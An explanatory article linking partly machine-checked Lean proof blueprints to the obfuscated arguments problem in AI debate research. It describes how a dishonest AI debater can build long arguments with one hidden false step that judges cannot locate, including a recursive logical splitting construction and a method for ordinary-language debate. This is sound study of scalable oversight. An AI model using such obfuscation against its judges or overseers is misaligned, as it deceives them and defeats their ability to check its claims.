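# Hidden false steps in partly formalized proof graphs

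## Proof graphs with machine-checked and unchecked nodes

A proof graph represents a mathematical argument. Each node is a definition, lemma or theorem, and an edge between two nodes means that the statement or proof of one uses the other. Mathematicians draw these graphs when planning the long work of translating a proof into a language that a computer can check, and language models have begun to draft the graphs too. Until the project is finished, a computer has checked the proofs at only some nodes, and the others rest on prose or a reference to the literature.

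A great deal of correct work can depend on a false statement at one unchecked node. Research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, describes a similar problem called obfuscated arguments. An argument for a false conclusion may have so many steps, and so few false ones, that neither debater can feasibly find an error. Whether a partly formalized graph reintroduces this problem depends first on exactly what the computer has checked.

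### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks statements and proofs written in a formal language. The examples here all come from Lean, whose users also maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. Lean users rarely write out every inference. They write short commands, called tactics, that generate the detailed proof, and a small component called the kernel then accepts or rejects that proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as having only the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check that they are correct. A buggy tactic may generate an invalid proof, but the kernel will reject it, so users don't have to trust the tactics as long as the kernel itself has no bugs.

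According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, Lean's acceptance of a proof means that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof because someone declared it. Lean comes with three standard mathematical axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice. Users may add others, and Lean cannot check whether these are true or even consistent. In a two-line example from the manual's *Axioms* chapter, the first line declares a contradiction as an axiom and the second uses it to give a proof of 2 = 5 that the kernel accepts.

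Unfinished proofs work the same way internally. A user who has stated a lemma but not proved it writes the placeholder "sorry" in place of the proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, and later theorems can use the lemma as if it were proved. The placeholder invokes an axiom, sorryAx, that supplies a proof of any statement, true or false.

A user can ask Lean to list every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through its lemmas. The list includes sorryAx if the theorem's proof or any lemma it depends on contains a placeholder. The blue check marks that people see in the editor during everyday work show only that a theorem's own proof is complete, and the lemmas it uses may still contain placeholders. Both the marks and the list are reliable only if the proof's author is honest. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For serious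 cases, it recommends a tool that builds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and compares the resulting theorem with a statement kept in a separate, trusted file.

### How a blueprint joins prose to code

A blueprint is the written plan of a formalization project, together with its graph. The format comes from leanblueprint, a tool by Patrick Massot. The author writes mathematical prose in LaTeX and adds a few commands. One names the Lean declaration that corresponds to a statement, another lists the nodes that a statement or proof uses, and a third marks the statement or proof as done in Lean. The tool turns the LaTeX into a web page and a coloured graph.

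In that original design Lean has no part in drawing the graph. Han (2023), in *CFP*, asked blueprint users on the Lean community's forum what they wanted improved, and the replies are a good record of how people made these graphs at the time. The edges came purely from what the author had declared. Massot defended this as an important feature, since collecting the cross-references in a text would miss many real dependencies. He also confirmed that the software did not check the graph for cycles, although a cycle among prose lemmas would be circular reasoning. Terence Tao, who was running a large project with the tool, said that he had deleted edges leading back to core definitions because they cluttered the picture. (A month later Massot (2024) announced that the displayed graph would by default leave out redundant edges, so authors no longer had to delete them by hand.)

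*LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that computes the edges from declarations the author tags in the Lean code, instead of relying on handwritten ones. Starting from a tagged theorem, the tool follows the constants in the statement and proof, and the constants inside those, until it reaches another tagged declaration or an axiom. Converting five existing projects revealed mistakes in carefully handwritten blueprints. One theorem in the blueprint for Carleson's theorem on Fourier series supported no other result, because the Lean proof used a related theorem instead. In the Brownian motion project, the blueprint had no edge for a lemma that the proofs used. Computed edges can also expose an incorrect statement. Tao noticed that a lemma about an Erdős problem was wrong as stated when he saw that its AI-generated proof did not depend on the lemmas around it.

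LeanArchitect also computes the "done" marks. It marks a proof as done if there are no placeholders in the proof or in its dependencies up to the next tagged nodes. A theorem therefore counts as done even if it relies on a tagged, unproved lemma, as long as the rest of its proof is complete. This follows the older practice. In the thread that Han began, Yaël Dillies explained that a node often turns green before its prerequisites because people like to write up the corollaries of a big theorem before anyone has formalized the theorem.

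The mark on a statement has changed in meaning more than the mark on a proof. In 2023, Tao described it as a person's judgment that the Lean statement was satisfactory. He thought this was harder to automate, because a first attempt may compile without being what one wants to prove. LeanArchitect adds the mark whenever the statement contains no placeholder. This makes the mark easier to keep up to date, but readers can no longer infer from it that anyone compared the Lean statement with the prose.

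### Three states of a node

A node can be in one of three states, and the guarantee on its edges differs in each.

In a *checked node* both statement and proof are formal, and the kernel has accepted the proof. The dependencies of such a node are facts about the code. If the proof relies on a lemma, the lemma's name occurs in it or in something it calls, so a program can list everything the proof uses and be sure that the list is complete. (A blueprint with hand-declared edges may still draw them wrongly, as the Carleson example shows.)

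A *placeholder node* has a formal statement but no finished proof. The kernel has confirmed that the statement is well formed, and the node's links to the definitions in its statement and to any checked theorems that use it are as reliable as those of a checked node. Its links to the lemmas that the missing proof is supposed to use are less reliable. LeanArchitect lets the author name these lemmas in the placeholder and draws the edges, but nothing checks whether the lemmas suffice or whether the proof will need them. Zhu and colleagues give an example with both inferred and declared edges, a five-node graph ending in the theorem that addition of natural numbers is commutative. The proof is by induction. Lean has verified the base case, and from it the tool infers a link to the lemma that 0 + a = a. The inductive step is a placeholder, and the author declared its link to a second lemma.

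A *prose-only node* has no counterpart in Lean. A person or a language model declares its edges, so they have no machine guarantee in either direction. Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation of their tool that authors must manage such nodes by hand until somebody writes a Lean declaration for them. A Lean proof cannot invoke a statement that does not exist in Lean, so if a blueprint shows a checked theorem depending on a prose-only lemma, the checked proof does not actually use that lemma. A prose-only node can therefore support only nodes that are themselves unchecked.

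Placeholder nodes and prose-only nodes are both *informal nodes*, since neither has a machine-checked proof. An *informal leaf* is an informal node that the graph does not break down further. A *cited leaf* is an informal leaf whose only support is a reference to published work.

### The conditional theorem

Take a graph with six nodes, in which T is the theorem that the project is after.

| Node | Uses | Statement | Proof |
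|---|---|---|---|
| T | A, B | formal | checked |
| A | C, L1 | formal | checked |
| B | L1, L2 | formal | checked |
| C | no other node | formal | checked |
| L1 | no other node | formal | placeholder, with a page of prose |
| L2 | no other node | formal | placeholder, with a reference to a paper |

Four of the six nodes are green, T among them. What has the kernel established? In Lean a proof that P implies Q is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. The proof of B is an expression built from two ingredients that nobody has yet supplied, a proof of L1 and a proof of L2. The proof of A is built from the missing proof of L1 and the real proof of C. If one substitutes both into the proof of T, the result is a long expression with just two unsupplied ingredients, and if one treats these as inputs, the expression is a function that turns proofs of L1 and L2 into a proof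 of T. So the kernel has established

(L1 and L2) implies T,

and for a graph with informal leaves L1 to Lk under its conclusion, the general form is

(L1 and L2 and … and Lk) implies T.

This implication is the *conditional theorem* of a partly formalized graph, and it is all that the checked work proves. If L1 is false, the implication is still true, because any implication with a false premise is true. The four green nodes are also still correct, but they have no bearing on whether T holds. Checking C again, or finding a more elegant proof of A from the same two lemmas, would not change that.

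Lean offers several ways to record the conditions on T. If L1 and L2 are left as placeholders, the list of axioms for T contains sorryAx, which shows that there is a gap but not where it is or whether there are others. If L1 and L2 are declared as named axioms, the list includes both names. They can also be written into the statement of T as explicit hypotheses, in which case no extra axiom appears in the list. T depends on L1 and L2 in all three cases, but a reader who has only the list with sorryAx must check the graph or the source code to find out what is being assumed.

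Suppose L2 exists only in prose. The Lean proof of B can no longer refer to it, so B also becomes a placeholder node, and the conditional theorem becomes only "(L1 and B) implies T". Human readers must again check the step from L1 and L2 to B. Formally stating a leaf, even without proving it, therefore lets the machine check the reasoning directly above it, but the formal statement may differ from the sentence in the paper.

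False leaves occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues describe a project to formalize a version of Taylor's theorem for functions between normed spaces. GPT-5 Pro drafted a proof and a Lean file of tagged lemmas with placeholders, which Aristotle, an automated prover, then tried to fill. After a round of refinement, Aristotle had proved all but three lemmas. It failed on those three because the draft mistakenly used Lean's ordinary derivative for functions that were differentiable only on a closed interval, which made the affected lemmas false as stated. A person corrected the statements and proved what remained. Asking the language model to refine the plan had not reliably fixed the causes of failure, partly because the prover's output was little more than a list of unsolved nodes. Until the correction, a checked proof that used one of the false lemmas would have been a valid inference from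 a false premise, and it would have had the same colour in the graph as any other checked proof.

### How common informal nodes are

The largest count comes from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who collected 53 blueprint graphs from public projects to train DAPS, a program that suggests useful lemmas to automated provers. The graphs have 3,805 nodes and 4,651 edges in total. Of the nodes, 2,728 are formal and 1,077 (28.3%) are informal.

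The share of informal nodes varies widely around the average. Fourteen graphs have no informal nodes, and in another fourteen most nodes are informal. The prime number theorem project has 38 informal nodes out of 525, and the Brownian motion project has 160 out of 458. Five projects account for nearly half of all the informal nodes. Chen and colleagues put the lowest formal share of any project at 29%, but their project-by-project table includes two graphs with no formal nodes, one of them a 30-node chapter of the Fermat's Last Theorem project. The Fermat project contributes eleven of the 53 graphs, one per chapter, so there are closer to 41 separate repositories. A few of those are test projects, including one named "Junk-Test".

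The 28.3% figure probably underestimates the share of nodes without a checked proof. Chen and colleagues excluded projects that were missing too many formal statements, which removed the graphs with the most prose. They also sorted nodes into only two classes, statements with Lean proofs and statements that exist only in LaTeX, with no class for placeholder nodes. If they counted placeholders as formal, the share without a checked proof is higher, by an amount that cannot be calculated from their figures.

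The graphs also have few edges, about 1.2 per node. Chen and colleagues extracted Mathlib's dependencies from compiled code and found an average of 24 per node. Most of that difference is bookkeeping that no author would draw, and counting only links to a theorem, lemma or axiom leaves Mathlib with a little over two per node. Still, one graph in the collection has 160 nodes and 18 edges, and another has 35 nodes and no edges, so these graphs do not record the arguments in their projects.

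### Where a graph stops

In *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, Park (2026) has the analyst explicitly fix a boundary before measuring anything about a proof. The boundary is the set of inputs accepted as starting points, which may include assumptions, basic notions, external results and unresolved inputs. Park defines the depth of a node as the number of edges on the longest path to it from a starting point. In the six-node graph, T has depth 2, and C, L1 and L2 have depth 0.

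Park stresses that depth 0 means only that a theorem's proof lies outside the current expansion. C might be a two-line calculation and L2 the main result of a hundred-page paper, yet both have depth 0. Park therefore calls depth "axiom-relative" only when the expansion leaves no external theorem unexpanded, and "boundary-relative" otherwise. The paper is a proposal and reports no measurements on real proofs, but the distinction does not depend on them. Even a finished Lean project has a boundary, which consists of the standard axioms and the rules of the logic. In a partly formalized project, the boundary also includes every informal leaf, and its position depends on how far the authors chose to go, or on how a language model happened to divide the argument when it drafted the plan.

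That choice changes what a reader has to judge. The paper behind L2 could enter the graph as one cited leaf, or as forty informal leaves of a few pages each, joined by checked proofs. In the second version, the kernel checks more of the reasoning, but the reader has to judge forty claims that perhaps nobody has stated before, instead of one that a specialist may recognize immediately. The conditional theorem needs all forty to be true.

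## The obfuscated arguments problem

A reader who has to judge forty claims before believing a theorem would benefit from an opponent with a reason to find and point out a false one. AI debate is a proposal to provide that opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two AI agents against each other on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. A long argument can be represented as a tree in which each claim rests on smaller ones. A debater that can identify a false claim can steer the debate towards it until the two sides disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. The judge follows one path down the tree and accepts the other claims because neither debater challenged them. There is some evidence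 that debate helps human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants, in which human judges improved after debates about scientific and technological discoveries, while weaker language models in the same role showed no comparable gain in most settings.

Irving and colleagues were also optimistic because they had proved that, if both sides play optimally, a judge limited to a modest (polynomial) amount of computation can get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE. This class appears to include problems far beyond what the judge could solve alone. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters will sometimes know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step towards it is wrong, and a dishonest opponent can exploit this.

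### Four conditions

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the problem in December 2020, after more than a year of trying out debate with human participants at OpenAI. An obfuscated argument, in their account, meets four conditions:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. The argument fails because of a small number of false steps.
3. The argument is so large that nobody is likely to find a false step by going through it in any simple way.
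4. Neither debater knows where the false steps are.

The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Someone can be sure that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong, as happened in an early case from the OpenAI experiments. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, suggested that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so that its water would go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. The perpetual motion argument is simpler,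 but relying on it defeats the purpose of debate, which is to let a judge settle a dispute by checking one small claim. The judge would instead have to weigh two whole arguments in a subject that the judge does not understand.

A dishonest debater can make debate useless for training without winning, by forcing most debates to end in a draw. *Debate update* includes a rule that ends a debate when neither side will pay to continue. In a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said she worried just as much about forced draws as about dishonest wins.

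Barnes and Christiano observed that people debating in ordinary language can often deliberately create situations where optimal play is computationally intractable, in a form that looks much like honest argument. This observation was new, but they credit Irving and others with pointing out years earlier that optimal play can be intractable.

### The experiments on physics questions

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had people play the roles that AI systems would later take. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In a typical problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters argue over whether the water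 level will fall, rise or stay the same when the ice melts.

The team avoided mathematical questions partly because they were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics. They cited the proofs in the 2018 paper, which assume debaters with unlimited computation. So the experiments never tested the kind of argument in a blueprint.

At first the debaters exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and Barnes and colleagues planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. They would compare the workers' answers with those people gave before seeing any argument and after reading a single explanation. But the workers tended to rush. The team then used better judges who could question the debaters, and the debates still failed to work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team dropped the statistical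 comparisons and aimed instead for a judge to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They ran debates mostly among themselves, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, and changed the rules. When they hired judges through another site, Positly, they screened for people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would be attentive but still find the physics hard.

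By 2020 the debates had an explicit structure in which each debater supported an answer with subclaims and the next round took up one disputed subclaim. Barnes and Christiano drew the resulting arguments as trees and gave three examples of obfuscated ones, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node holds a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, answering "yes" to the first two subquestions should lead to the conclusion "It speeds up". The argument fails if a node does not follow from the nodes beneath it, or if one of the dishonest answers is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to go over every node. At the early branches, they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

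They also drew two honest trees for comparison, which were not much tidier. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement at its leaves was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. The other tree had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Its author expected the honest side to lose if the judge had to rule on one particular node as written, and would have had to rework that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg.

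*Debate update* gives no figures for how many obfuscated arguments the team built, how often judges accepted one, or how long another physicist would need to find the flaw. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and looked them over, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works, and that other people need not be convinced. She also said that she might find such an argument suspicious in mechanics, because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable approach looks like.

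Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) go further in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier experiments and inferring that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. The Bernoulli debate fits that description. The trees are better evidence for the narrower claim that people who know a subject can deliberately construct arguments whose flaws they cannot easily locate themselves. Barnes and Christiano also found examples of obfuscation in free-text debates, but the dishonest side had so many cruder tricks available that it was less clear how much obfuscation added.

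### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

Suppose an honest debater presents a long, correct argument, and the opponent replies that it contains a mistake too well hidden to find. In a second debate, the dishonest debater presents a long argument with one false step, and the honest debater gives the same reply, this time truthfully. In both debates, one side says the chance of an error is low enough to trust the argument, and the other says it is too high. A step the judge checks is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, so the judge cannot tell the two debates apart without checking a large part of the argument.

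A judge cannot reliably recognize obfuscated arguments by their length, their complexity, or the fact that a single error can invalidate them, because the honest trees had the same features. Asking whether an argument gives the debater's real reason for believing the conclusion does not help either. An expert may have reached a correct answer through shortcuts and intuition that a layperson cannot check, so the expert has to construct a longer argument that follows a different route to persuade the judge.

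An honest debater with a correct argument could defend it by convincing the judge that any mistake in it would have been easy for the opponent to find. The opponent's failure to find one would then be evidence that there is none. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a requirement to their account of the problem, that the honest debater cannot convince the judge of this. That may be because mistakes in the argument really would be hard to find, because the debater does not know whether they would be, or because the debater knows only from long experience with similar problems and cannot put that knowledge into an argument. A debater who wants to say that the opponent's argument looks contrived has the same difficulty. "I have solved many of these, and this approach usually gets messy" may be an excellent reason for suspicion, but the judge cannot check it.

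### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography that is the product of two large primes. A primality test such as Miller–Rabin can quickly show that the number is composite without revealing its factors, which are extremely hard to find.

The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test T, which classifies the number as composite, and supports the test with a two-step proof that a lemma L is true and that L implies T always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater also argues in two steps. He chooses a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and none greater than X, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but supposedly cannot say which. If she could reliably pick the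 false claim, she could factor the number by repeating the process.

Taken literally, the first split is easier than that. When a number is the product of two different primes, one is below its square root and the other above it. If X is below the square root, the claim about larger factors must be false, and if X is above it, the claim about smaller factors must be. The example works once the debaters consider only numbers up to the square root, where there is exactly one prime factor to find. Suppose the dishonest debater cuts this range at a point where the factor is equally likely to lie on either side, and claims that neither part contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the honest debater can only guess which. Her chance of guessing correctly through twenty such cuts is about one in a million, and it would take roughly a thousand to get down to a single number. The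 judge can then check by division whether that number is a factor. It almost certainly is not, so the dishonest debater's last claim turns out to be correct.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's complaint and say that the proof about the primality test contains a mistake too hard to find. As the two sides expand their arguments, every claim in the honest argument will be correct, and so will nearly every claim in the dishonest one.

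Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof about the test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then count in the proof's favour, and the judges could ban arguments that work like the dishonest one. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof is not very long. She and Christiano worried that other cases would have no such giveaway.

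### A construction in formal logic

An appendix to *Debate update* shows how to hide a false step in an argument of any size. The construction uses only "if … then", written ⇒. The statement P ⇒ Q is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Let F be the false conclusion. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true, as far as either debater can tell, and makes two claims:

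- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together the two claims imply F. Since F is false, claim (2) is true exactly when A is false. So one claim is true and the other is false, and the debaters can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

To defend claim (1), the dishonest debater picks another 50% statement, B, and replaces the claim with two more:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

A third statement, C, does the same for claim (2):

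- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The argument now has four leaves. Suppose A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because each is an implication with a true conclusion. But A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, (2.1) is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, and (2.2) is true because it starts from that false statement. If C is false, (2.1) is true, and (2.2) is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one.

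Suppose instead that A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, which makes both (2.1) and (2.2) true. If B is true, (1.1) is false and (1.2) is true. If B is false, (1.1) is true and (1.2) is false.

| A | Other statement that matters | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B is true | (1.1) B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

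If A, B and C behave like independent coin tosses, each row has probability one quarter, so each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one.

The dishonest debater can keep splitting claims indefinitely, using a fresh statement P to split any claim S into P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S. If S is true, both parts are true. If S is false, exactly one part is false, the first if P is true and the second if P is false. Splitting every leaf therefore doubles the number of leaves, but there is still only one false leaf. The chance that any given leaf is false halves at each level, reaching 1 in 1,024 after ten levels.

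A judge who checks ten of the 1,024 leaves at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one, and needs to check 512 for an even chance. Knowing the odds for each leaf does not help much either. If the judge accepts that every leaf has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false and treats the leaves as independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 37%, but the honest debater knows that it is zero. Every inference from the leaves up to F is valid, and a proof assistant would accept all of them.

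In the logical version, the added statements can be unrelated to the subject, but an argument that kept bringing in distant digits of π, for example, would look very strange. Barnes and Christiano give a more careful method for ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim related to the topic that is probably true if the answer being defended is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and have enough content to support the answer if assumed. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends these new claims in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected a set of substantial false claims that, if assumed, make a false conclusion easy to reach.

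### Planted flaws, honest mistakes and ambiguous wording

A dishonest debater might also slip a false lemma into a long proof and remember where it is. Debate has a good answer to that. The plan is to train two copies of the same model, so whatever one debater knows, the other should know too. Barnes and Christiano's rules also let a debater give up a small part of its score to choose which claim the next round examines. An honest debater who knows where the error is can pay a few times, reach the error and win back more than it spent. A dishonest debater who pays to search through a correct argument never gets the money back. These payments work because somebody knows where the flaw is, and with an obfuscated argument nobody does. (If the author of a proof knows more than its readers, a planted flaw may be just as hard for them to find, but then there is at least one party who could reveal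 it.)

Honest mistakes also differ in that the author, and usually the readers, believe the conclusion, so nobody is looking for a false step that they know must exist. Such a mistake may be easy to see for the first person who reads the right page closely. *Debate update* mentions incorrect proofs that people believed for years as a sign that bad arguments can be hard to tell from good ones. These cases are good evidence that a false step can escape readers who have no particular reason to suspect it, but weaker evidence about readers who already know the conclusion is false, because that knowledge changes how hard people search.

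Unclear language caused many of the earlier failures in the experiments. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that does not make the water spill. The water would spill if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but it doesn't. The debater could switch between these meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which step the opponent attacked. Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy does not know which meaning will be convenient later, so it has to commit to one or risk contradicting itself. Other arguments made claims that were all true but misleading when taken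 together, so they also added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported.

Neither remedy helps against an obfuscated argument. For example, the claim "No prime factor of this number lies between these two values" is unambiguous, and a saved copy of the debater would repeat it consistently.

### Which arguments a judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely only on arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there were one. Some arguments are small enough for the debaters to search until they find even a single false step. Others are robust, meaning that the conclusion fails only if many steps are false, and a few random checks would then probably find one.

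*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates robustness with a debater who claims that most published papers support some claim, and lists two-thirds of all the papers as support. If there is no majority, at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of the list, must be listed wrongly. A single random check then has a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and ten checks will expose it about 94% of the time. If the debater instead lists 50 papers out of 99, one wrong entry removes the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. An argument that needs every one of its steps is just as fragile, because one false step makes it fail.

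According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that is short enough to write out in full and that an efficient randomized procedure can check. This is a large retreat from the 2018 result, which had raised hopes of reaching PSPACE. A reader of *Debate update* suggested having both debaters write out their whole arguments at the start, so that each could quote an unsupported step from the other's text. The reply was that this works, and is close to how one would run debate in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano also point out that with enough computing power to check every step of a written-out argument, debate becomes unnecessary, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could read the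 entire proof.

They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments this small or this robust. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident after checking each step. They saw two options for such cases. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find ways to trust what a model has learned from its data without having it argue each case. Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. have since pursued the first option, with protocols in which a debater who relies on a fragile argument loses.

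## Whether the problem carries over to partly formalized proofs

The argument that partly formalized proof graphs bring back the obfuscated arguments problem has five premises:

1. The conclusion needs every informal leaf under it to be true.
2. One false leaf is enough to support a false conclusion.
3. Nobody can cheaply find the false leaf.
4. The graph looks like the graph of a correct proof.
5. Machine-checking the edges changes none of this.

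If all five premises hold for a graph, its readers are no better off than a debate judge facing an obfuscated argument. The first two premises are mostly matters of logic, while the other three depend on the kind of mathematics in the leaves and on who is looking for the error.

### A valid proof with the whole error in its leaves

The formal-logic construction by Barnes and Christiano shows that a graph can satisfy the first three premises even if a kernel has accepted every inference in it. Its smallest version supports a false statement F with four leaves, exactly one of which is false:

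- p: B ⇒ A
- q: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- r: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- s: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

In Lean a proof of an implication is a function, so applying q to p gives a proof of A, and applying s to r gives a proof of A ⇒ F. Applying the second result to the first gives a proof of F. The whole formal proof is the expression (s r)(q p), and the kernel accepts it whatever A, B, C and F are. With 1,024 leaves the expression contains 1,023 such applications, all valid.

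Nested implications like q and s can be written in a more familiar form. In classical logic, (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S is equivalent to "if P is false, then S", so splitting a claim S into P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S gives a proof by cases, one where P is true and one where P is false. Mathematicians sometimes use such proofs when they don't know whether P is true. By 1934, number theorists had shown that the class numbers of imaginary quadratic fields grow without bound by proving it once on the assumption that a generalized Riemann hypothesis is true and once on the assumption that it is false. They proved both cases, but in an obfuscated argument one of the two cases is wrong, and one can't tell which without knowing whether P is true.

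### The conclusion needs every leaf

A graph's conditional theorem assumes every leaf that the proof uses, so the first premise is correct about the proof that the graph records. But it overstates how fragile the theorem is, because a lemma may be false as stated even though the proof needs only a true part of it. Suppose a leaf covers all whole numbers n, fails only at n = 0, and the proof applies it only when n is at least 5. The author can add the missing condition, and the kernel will confirm that the nodes above still follow.

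Mathematicians may also know a second proof of T that relies on different leaves. T then holds if all the leaves of either proof are true. Lean's list of axioms for T covers only the proof in the file, so it would not show that a second proof exists.

### False theorems and unsupported theorems

A valid argument for a false conclusion T must have at least one false premise, and one is enough to derive T. The second premise is therefore correct, but its converse is not, because a conclusion can be true even when a leaf is false. The crudest way to exploit a false premise is to include T as a leaf under another name and derive T from it in one step.

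*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem, which is true, is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The prose proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that this product is never negative for such x. Both steps are false, because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. If the two steps were leaves in a proof graph, the inference from them to the theorem would still be valid.

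Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to a GPT-6 Astra chatbot and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a correct formal proof using the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This proof verified the theorem but left the errors in the prose proof. Those errors matter when people use the lemmas for other purposes. For example, a mathematician who takes the factorization from the prose proof because "the theorem is verified" will be using a false equation.

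A reader who finds a false leaf learns that the graph does not prove T, but needs a counterexample or a proof of "not T" to learn that T is false. Either would also help the honest debater whom Barnes and Christiano describe, who cannot convey to the judge that the conclusion is false. A mathematician who knows that T is false can often write the reason in Lean. The kernel can then combine the proof of "not T" with the conditional theorem to prove that at least one leaf is false. This doesn't identify the false leaf, but the proof of "not T" is enough to stop people from believing T.

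Honest mistakes are therefore the more worrying case in mathematics. They fall outside the strict definition of an obfuscated argument because T is false and nobody knows it.

### Nobody can cheaply find the false leaf

In the formal-logic construction, anyone who knew whether the added statements were true could find the false leaf quickly. Each statement's truth value settles one level of the tree, so ten truth values are enough to find one false leaf among 1,024. Whoever builds the argument therefore needs a large supply of relevant statements that are too hard for anyone to decide.

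Ordinary mathematical arguments may seldom have enough places to hide an error. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the computational complexity of debate, a reader suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in particular circumstances that people could learn to recognize. Such an argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but the reader thought it might often be hard. The reader proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing, to see whether something prevents it.

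A reply in the same discussion distinguished weak obfuscation from the kind found in factoring. In the weak kind, which is common, someone gives the best answer found so far, knowing that more work might produce a better one, and an opponent with more resources can usually win. One could settle these cases by giving each side extra resources in turn and seeing whether the answer changes. Factoring is harder because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is extremely wide. For the reader's suggestion to work, someone would have to show that such gaps occur only alongside other structure that a debater could exploit.

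Mathematicians can make partial progress on many lemmas they doubt by trying special cases, looking for a weaker bound, or checking whether the lemma implies something absurd. The objection is therefore plausible for much of mathematics, but it relies on what is true of typical lemmas and may not hold for a particular leaf. The proof about class numbers shows that undecided statements do come up in natural arguments, although a single split on such a statement would be easier to investigate than ten levels of splits.

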